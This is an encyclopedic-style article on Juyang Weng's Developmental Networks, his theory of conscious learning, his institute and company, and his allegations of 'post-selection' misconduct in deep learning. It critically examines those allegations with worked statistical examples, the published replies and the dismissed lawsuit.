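Zheng's *Optimality and Hierarchical Representation in Emergent Neural Turing Machines* (2018), a Michigan State dissertation, is about DN-2-style networks and their use in navigation. In the main outdoor experiment, the group trained a network to follow walkways around campus. A phone ran the network and received route directions from Google, and a separate camera supplied the images. The group then tested the network on new routes with its weights frozen and reported a real-world error rate of 0.78%. Weng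 and colleagues distinguished between recoverable departures from the user's intention and failures such as hitting an obstacle or stopping permanently. Most errors involved things missing from the training, such as bicycles in the middle of the path and people on skateboards.

That is a respectable result for a small system on a phone, and the new routes make it a better test than SAIL's recorded corridors, though the paths, bushes and obstacles were still similar to those in training. Weng also reports that, on campus navigation, a DN reached its lowest error after one pass through the data, while a convolutional network still had a considerably higher error after 500 passes. His group ran both systems, so the comparison doesn't show how the DN would do against a convolutional network tuned by specialists.

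The group also tested planning in a simulated maze. A teacher first trained 15 DN-2 agents in seven basic skills, such as going round an obstacle, and then led them along two routes to the same destination while the agents counted the cost of each. The agents then had to "think", by running through the routes without moving, and choose the one with the lower cost. All 15 chained their skills together, and all still learned both routes when noise was below 5%. With more noise, more agents failed on the route with five parts than on the one with three. The teacher had explicitly taught them how to think, how to compare costs and when to stop thinking, so the experiment shows that a DN can learn a planning procedure from a teacher, but doesn't show that it can invent one.

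Juan Castro-Garcia worked with Weng on language. In *Conscious Intelligence Requires Lifelong Autonomous Programming For General Purposes*, Weng (2020) describes a DN that learned 1,862 English and French sentences, containing 2,338 different words, one word at a time. Sentences with the same meaning led to the same state in both languages. The network stored 10,202 transitions, about 0.02% of the 46.6 million in the full table. It made no errors on clean input and was about 98% accurate when the signal made up 60% of the input's power.

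These figures measure how well the network recalled sentences under noise. Weng gives no accuracy for sentences the network hadn't learned. The words also reached the network as 12-bit codes instead of sounds or images of text. Weng wrote that he assumed the codes stood for patterns that a grounded system would form itself, but this leaves out much of the problem he criticises other researchers for skipping.

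### From automatic programming to conscious learning

Weng uses "autonomous programming for general purposes" to mean that a machine works out its own procedures for anything from tying shoelaces to writing software. He submitted the theory to *Nature* in June 2017, along with a companion paper on experiments. He argues that a DN can learn a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. A DN could use the physical world as its tape, learning programs from people and its surroundings and applying them to what it senses.

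Weng's argument is weak where it moves from running programs to creating them. In 1996, Yurii Rogozhin described a universal machine with only 22 instructions, which a DN could store in 22 hidden neurons. That network could in principle run any program, given unlimited tape, but somebody would still have to write the program. Weng's proof assumes that the DN has already learned the universal machine and the relevant tasks, and it doesn't explain how the network would find a good procedure for a new problem.

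In 2020 Weng linked this ability to consciousness. He argued that current AI is brittle because machines are unaware of themselves and their surroundings. A system trained on a fixed batch of data, for example, has no awareness of how it improved from its early mistakes. He concluded that credible AI requires consciousness, and that a machine should have some from "infancy" and use it to learn more. His proposed criterion was whether a machine can program itself for general purposes, rather than a list of tasks that a conscious adult machine should be able to do.

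He also listed eight necessary conditions, whose initials spell GENISAMA. The machine must be grounded in the physical world through its own sensors and effectors. Its internal representations must emerge from experience, and its signals must be natural, such as raw pixels rather than human-assigned labels. It must learn incrementally, inside a "skull" that no teacher can open. It must be attentive, motivated and able to abstract concepts from examples. In Weng's view, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue fails several of these conditions, because it didn't feel happy when it won and people gave it the board as symbols.

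Whether this is a theory of consciousness depends on what "consciousness" means. Weng treats it mostly as a set of abilities that observers can see in behaviour. Many philosophers use the word for subjective experience, and the matching and averaging rules have no bearing on whether a DN feels anything. Weng calls his model "a constructive proof that natural consciousness is computational", but that would follow only if the ability to program oneself were enough for consciousness, which is the point in dispute.

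Later events have also weakened the argument from brittleness. In their patent application, Weng and colleagues wrote that task-specific AI had no hope in natural settings and cited the lack of commercially available self-driving cars. Waymo's driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers in several American cities, using the laser sensors that the application criticised. Those cars still make mistakes, but they show that engineers can make a system much less brittle without first making it conscious.

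DN-3, which Weng had introduced by 2023, extends development back to conception. The network grows from a single simulated cell rather than a prepared set of areas, then forms its sensors, brain and motor areas in sequence. Pruning and Lobe Component Analysis guide the wiring without a central controller. Weng's home page lists a June 2022 preprint that presents "the first conscious learning algorithm", and a related paper appeared in the *International Journal of Humanoid Robotics* in 2024.

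No robot is known to have met Weng's criterion. In 2021 Weng wrote that his experiments and contests had not yet reached the goal of robots that learn consciously and make discoveries on their own. His CV of May 2025 describes DNs as having handled only the sort of concepts a young child learns, such as locations, costs, good and bad, and simple plans, and leaves using language to guide vision for future work.

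There is no known independent assessment of DN-3 or conscious learning either. Weng is an editor-in-chief of the journal that published the 2024 paper and, in 2020, the full theory of autonomous programming. The narrower work on navigation and planning has appeared more widely, in *Neural Networks* in 2019 and *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* in 2024.

### The Brain-Mind Institute

Weng thought few researchers knew enough to judge a model like the DN. In tutorials from 2011 onwards, he argued that understanding the brain and mind requires six disciplines: biology, neuroscience, psychology, computer science, electrical engineering and mathematics. The Brain-Mind Institute (BMI) was his attempt to teach all six together. Its website went live on 15 September 2011, when Weng described the institute as located at Michigan State, with international participation. He dates his presidency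 from 4 April 2012, and the institute is now a non-profit registered in Michigan.

BMI-branded workshops took place at Fudan each December from 2011 to 2013. An annual International Conference on Brain-Mind began in East Lansing in 2012, moved to Beijing in 2014 and joined a larger neural-network conference in 2015. Weng's home page lists summer schools every year from 2013 to 2017, some lasting two months or more. *Brain-Mind Magazine*, which he founded in June 2012 and edits, publishes articles for the public on how brains work, alone and in groups.

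In November 2012, Weng self-published his textbook, *Natural and Artificial Intelligence: Introduction to Computational Brain-Mind*, through BMI Press, with a second edition in 2019. It is the main book-length account of the DN. The institute's home page lists no summer school after 2017, and the most recent initiative it lists is a Machine Conscious Learning Project, dated December 2021.

### GENISAMA and the AIML contests

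Weng registered GENISAMA LLC on 30 November 2015 to turn DNs into products. Its stated goal is to make wearable, phone-based systems that learn vision, hearing and language in real time. In 2021 Weng wrote that the company had produced a series of wearable "robots", which he called the first products capable of general-purpose autonomous programming. He didn't name any of them or mention customers or sales. His CV gives the same address in Okemos, Michigan, for himself, the institute and the company, which suggests that both organizations are small. It also lists NSF, DARPA, Microsoft Research, General Motors and Toyota among the supporters of his research, but that list covers his whole academic career and isn't evidence that any of them funded GENISAMA.

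The AIML (Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning) contests were the closest thing to an outside trial of DNs. Weng was general chair of all four, from 2016 to 2019. In the 2016 contest, each team had to use one learning program for three tasks: navigating by sight, recognising sounds, and learning English and French. The organisers capped the number of neurons so that teams couldn't win just by using more computing power. They scored each entry by its average error over its whole "lifetime" of learning, which rewarded programs that learned quickly.

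Teams could use any software, including Google's TensorFlow, but all of them chose the open-source DN program. Weng described the contest as apparently the first independent demonstration that one program could learn such different tasks. The contest had some value because it got other people to use DNs, but since no team used another kind of system, it couldn't show whether a DN was better than the alternatives.

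## Charges against deep learning, the lawsuit and his present role

Weng left Michigan State two years after the last AIML contest. His CV lists his professorship as ending on 15 May 2021, after nearly 29 years at the university. His Michigan State home page, *Juyang Weng*, calls him a "former faculty member", and other accounts call him retired. There is no known university announcement of his departure, and none of these sources gives a reason for it.

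By then he had been accusing other AI researchers of misconduct for about five years. He alleges that researchers took ideas from Cresceptron for later image-recognition networks without credit. He also accuses researchers of misleading the public by training many networks and reporting only the best.

### The claim that others copied Cresceptron

Weng's first charge was plagiarism. His home page lists an essay from about 2016 or 2017 on whether many deep convolutional networks involve "academic dishonesty", and a video from May 2020 titled *Did Turing Awards Go to Plagiarism?* Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had won the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. In a 2021 paper, Weng wrote more mildly that other well-known networks for 3-D recognition "followed many key ideas of Cresceptron".

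Similarity doesn't establish copying, so Weng would need to show that the later researchers knew about Cresceptron and took something from it that they couldn't have found elsewhere. Convolutional networks, for instance, existed before Cresceptron. He has a better case that later work on max-pooling in images should have cited Cresceptron, though the researchers may have missed the paper or reached the idea independently. No public reply from the three prizewinners is known.

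### Training, validation and test sets

The misconduct charge concerns how researchers measure a network's performance. They usually divide their data into three parts. The network learns from the training set, which Weng calls the fit set. The researchers then use the validation set to compare versions of the network, which may differ in their random starting weights or in settings such as the number of layers. They should not use the test set until they have chosen the final version.

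Weng uses "post-selection" to mean training several networks and keeping the ones that do best on the validation set. In *On "Deep Learning" Misconduct* (2022), he argues that researchers who do this commit two offences, hiding the results of the worse networks and cheating by describing a score as a test result when they used the same data to choose the network. He compares them to a lottery winner who presents his numbers as a winning technique without mentioning how many tickets he bought. He adds that he does not claim anyone intended to hide or cheat.

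Suppose a team trains 20 networks and checks each on 100 validation cases. Every network has a true error of 20%, meaning that it would get 20% of an unlimited supply of new cases wrong. On only 100 cases, the number of mistakes varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. The lowest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the best network will show an error of about 12.5%. On new data it will still get 20% wrong. (This assumes that the networks make their mistakes independently. If they tend to fail on the same cases, the gap is smaller.)

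That is Weng's lottery, but networks often differ in quality as well as luck. Suppose their true errors also vary around 20%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard deviation of the scores is then √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, and the best network will have a measured error of about 9%. Half of the variance in the scores comes from luck and half from quality, so about half of the chosen network's apparent advantage is real, and its true error is about 15%. Its score is misleading, but the team was right to choose it, because a network picked at random would get 20% wrong on average.

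Weng wants researchers to report the average error of all the networks they trained, and preferably the best, worst and quartiles too. This would show readers how much the results varied. In the second case, though, the average would be about 5 points higher than the error of the network people will use.

### A classifier that guesses until it is right

Weng (2023) invented a deliberately bad classifier, "nearest neighbor with threshold", in *Why Deep Learning's Performance Data Are Misleading* to show how far selection can distort a score. It memorises the training set. Given a new image, it finds the most similar stored image and copies its label if the two are close enough. Otherwise it guesses a label at random. If the validation score isn't good enough, the researcher runs the program again with new guesses.

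With k cases to guess and l possible labels, the chance that one run gets everything right is 1/lᵏ. The chance that n runs all fail is

(1 − 1/lᵏ)ⁿ,

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With enough runs, some version will therefore score zero errors on the validation set, and on the test set too if the researcher uses it in the same way.

The proof is correct, but "enough" can be a very large number. For 100 cases with two possible labels, a pure guesser would need about 10³⁰ runs, which would take roughly 40 billion years at a trillion runs a second. The best of a million guessers would still get about a quarter wrong. The theorem shows that a validation score is worthless if the number of attempts is unlimited, but it doesn't show how misleading a score is after 20 attempts, or a million.

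Weng (2024) goes further in *Misconduct in Post-Selections and Deep Learning* with what he calls the Lost Luck theorem. It starts from the standard fact that the mean of a set of errors is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them. He concludes that every trained network, including the one that did best in validation, has the same expected error on a future test.

This doesn't follow, because a validation score is evidence about how good a network is. The theorem gives the right answer in the first example above, where all the networks are equally good. In the second, it predicts a 20% error for a network whose true error is about 15%. Weng allows for exceptions when there is "further information" about a network, such as its ability to form abstractions, but doesn't count the validation score as such information. Taken literally, the theorem would assign the same expected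 error to a network that had learned nothing and one that had learned well.

Weng argues in the same paper that cross-validation can't solve the problem. In cross-validation, researchers split their data into several parts, hold out each part in turn while training on the rest, and average the results. Weng shows that his guessing classifier can also reach zero errors under this procedure, even with a second, outer round of held-out data. But it does this by guessing again whenever it fails on the held-out part, so that part is no longer held out. In a properly nested procedure, researchers make all their attempts on the inner data and use the outer part only to score the final choice.

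### What a fresh test set changes

If the team in the second example tested its chosen network on 1,000 new cases, it would get a result within a point or so of 15%. The number of networks it had trained wouldn't matter, because it hadn't used those cases to choose between them. That would no longer be true if the team saw the result, changed the network and tested again on the same cases. Weng makes a reasonable complaint of this kind about the ImageNet image-recognition contests, where he says entrants could repeatedly check their results on the organisers' server before the deadline.

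In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images and tried well-known networks on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which they attributed mainly to the new images being slightly harder. Networks that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one too, whereas the Lost Luck theorem implies that the old ranking should not have predicted the new one.

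Weng also sets a stricter standard, that an independent body should hold the test set. This is a sensible precaution, but a researcher with access to a test set hasn't necessarily used it to choose a network. Some of the work covered by his charges also had an outside test. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, became known through CASP, a contest in which teams submit predictions before the correct structures are public. Some AI results of 2026, such as mathematical proofs in which a computer has checked every step, do not rely on validation scores.

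Weng's papers offer little evidence about what particular teams did. In the 2023 paper, he calls that evidence "beyond the scope", while *On "Deep Learning" Misconduct* refers readers to his court case for more detail. His one numerical comparison in that paper is between a 12% average error on handwritten digits, from a 2021 paper by Gao, Ascoli and Zhao, and a record of 0.23%. The figures come from different networks, so selection may not explain the gap.

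Weng's account of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is inconsistent. In the 2023 paper, he raises the possibility that people switched between versions of the program during its matches against Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, and explicitly says he does not claim this happened. But he also cites that paper as where he "alleged" that it did.

### The newsletter dialogues

Weng opened a debate on post-selection in the October 2023 issue of an IEEE newsletter that succeeded the one he founded in 2004. Hongxiang Qiu, a biostatistician at Michigan State, wrote the most careful reply in the February 2024 issue of IEEE CDS Newsletters.

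Qiu proved that the winning validation score is, on average, no higher than the true error of the best network in the group, and usually lower. The two are equal only if one network does at least as well as all the others on practically every case. In the second example above, the best of the 20 networks has a true error of about 12.5% on average, while the winning score is about 9%. Qiu recommended that researchers report how many networks they tried and all the validation scores.

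He also acknowledged that his result assumes the researchers had no separate test set, and that he had not calculated the size of the bias or ruled out the possibility that it disappears as the amount of data grows. In the example, the bias would be much smaller with 10,000 validation cases instead of 100. The chosen network would show an error of about 12.5% and have a true error of about 12.6%.

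Xiang Wu, Weng's longtime collaborator, reported an experiment with 30 networks. He and Weng had already compared 20 in a 2024 conference paper, *The Luckiest Network Gives the Average Error on Disjoint Tests*. Each of the 30 networks had to guide a simulated pedestrian along a pavement, obeying traffic lights and avoiding obstacles, using images from two cameras and GPS directions. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. After 20 passes through the training data, Wu picked the one with the lowest validation error. On a separate test set with new objects, its error was close to the average for all 30.

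This supports Weng's claim about choosing between random starts, at least for one kind of network and one task. It doesn't show that choosing between different designs or settings is useless, because Wu kept those the same. Weng called Wu's experiment the first he knew of in which a selected network was given a new test, but Recht's group had done this with many networks five years earlier.

Two more replies appeared in the May 2024 issue of IEEE CDS Newsletters. Bardia Ardakanian of Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran trained ten object-detection systems that differed in the starting weights of the part that chose training images. The system that scored best on validation scored near the average on the test set, and sometimes near the bottom.

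Badal Gami of Delhi Technological University re-examined his work on detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. He had trained 20 models and published the best validation score, 0.9185 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. He now gave the average as 0.8498, which can't be right because the mean scores he lists for the individual models are all above 0.85 and average about 0.88. The gap between the best score and the average is therefore closer to 0.04 than to the 0.07 he reported. He had no test set, so he couldn't measure how well the chosen model would do on new scans.

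These replies all broadly agreed with Weng. He had also put Qiu through 37 rounds of review, mostly about presentation. Weng invited LeCun, Bengio, Hinton and Alec Radford, a leading developer of language models, to take part. By his account, none responded.

### Whether Developmental Networks escape the problem

Weng says that his own networks avoid post-selection because his group trains only one network and counts its errors from the start of its "life". This argument has some merit, because a neuron in a Developmental Network replaces its random starting weights with its first input, so there is little to gain from trying many random starts. Counting errors throughout learning can also be a fair test if the network must respond before the teacher gives the answer.

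But people still choose the settings, such as the number of neurons and the point at which a connection drops out. In his 2024 paper, Weng counts tuning such settings by hand as misconduct, even in Fukushima's Neocognitron. By that standard, his group would also have to report every setting and version it tried. Training only one network doesn't make its score reliable if its designers have already adjusted the design after seeing earlier results on the same data.

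Wu's experiment included one DN-2, which reached its lowest error after a single pass through the data. Wu wrote that comparing DN-2 with the other networks was unfair because they learn in different ways, then concluded that DN-2 had learned much faster. Weng acknowledged that DN-2 needed more storage for its weights, although his own rules for comparing systems require equal resources.

### Complaints to journals and societies

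In June 2021, three weeks after leaving Michigan State, Weng sent *Nature* his *Report to Nature about Research Misconducts* (2021), which alleged gross ethical violations in 15 of the journal's papers. By the end of the month he had expanded the list to 25. That December he sent *Science* a similar complaint, *Data Deletions in AI Papers in Science since 2015* (2021), which he was still revising in February 2023. He also complained to *Communications of the ACM* about a paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton on the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

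Most of what is known about the responses comes from Weng. He writes that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which gives the Turing Award, produced an investigative report on his complaint about the 2018 prize, and that the report mentioned cross-validation as a future possibility. A committee of the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society also looked at his complaints. According to Weng, it rejected only a claim he hadn't made, that misconduct in deep learning had caused the society's lack of openness to his research. The society's 2023 president suggested "education". Weng does not report that any of these bodies found misconduct.

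In 2022 Weng made no claim about intent, but by February 2024 he was saying that a company committed "willful cheating" if it published such results again after he had alerted its management.

### The lawsuit

Weng and GENISAMA sued five organisations on 25 October 2022: the National Science Foundation; the ACM; the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes *Science*; Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*; and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. The claims were negligence and breach of contract against all five, and unfair business practice against Alphabet, according to the opinion of the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan in *Weng v. National Science Foundation et al* (2023). The court struck the first two versions of the complaint because Weng, who was representing himself, could not also represent his company. He filed a valid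 version on 27 December.

US federal courts can hear only certain kinds of cases. Weng relied mainly on diversity jurisdiction, which requires that no plaintiff be a citizen of the same state as any defendant. The court treated the ACM and AAAS as unincorporated associations, which count as citizens of every state where their members are citizens, and Weng had not shown which states those were. His CV lists him as a member of both, and if he belonged to either when he sued, his membership alone would have put a Michigan citizen on each side.

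Weng also argued that the case raised questions of federal law, but the court disagreed. Of the three laws he cited, one applies to claims against the United States, another applies to certain government supply contracts, and the third does not allow private lawsuits.

Judge Jane Beckering dismissed the case on 22 May 2023 for lack of jurisdiction, which meant the court could not consider whether the accusations were true. Weng appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit (No. 23-1567). No published account of the outcome is known.

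### Present role and recent work

Weng's CV of May 2025 lists him as president of both the Brain-Mind Institute and GENISAMA. He remains an editor-in-chief of the *International Journal of Humanoid Robotics* and edits a robotics book series with Ming Xie. He was programme chair of an AI conference in Kuala Lumpur in February 2025. *Developmental Networks with Foveation*, written with Wu, is the newest journal article on the CV. It appeared online in November 2024 and was due in the journal's 2025 volume. No published work from 2026 is known.

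His accusations cover work by three winners of the 2024 Nobel Prizes. Hinton shared the physics prize, largely for research that predates the ImageNet paper Weng complained about. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the chemistry prize for AlphaFold. The complaints described here came before the prizes.

Weng has come closest to a statement on AI regulation in *Misconducts in "Deep Learning" and Tolerance to new science of AMD* (Weng, 2022), a letter to the president of the IEEE. The letter also went to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as a comment on its draft framework for managing AI risks. Weng compares deep-learning researchers to a teacher who reports only the highest mark in the class. He says that, as far as he knows, the line of networks from Cresceptron to the Developmental Network is the only one free of post-selection. He asks what the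 president plans to do about misconduct and about tolerance for developmental research, but proposes no rules for AI companies.
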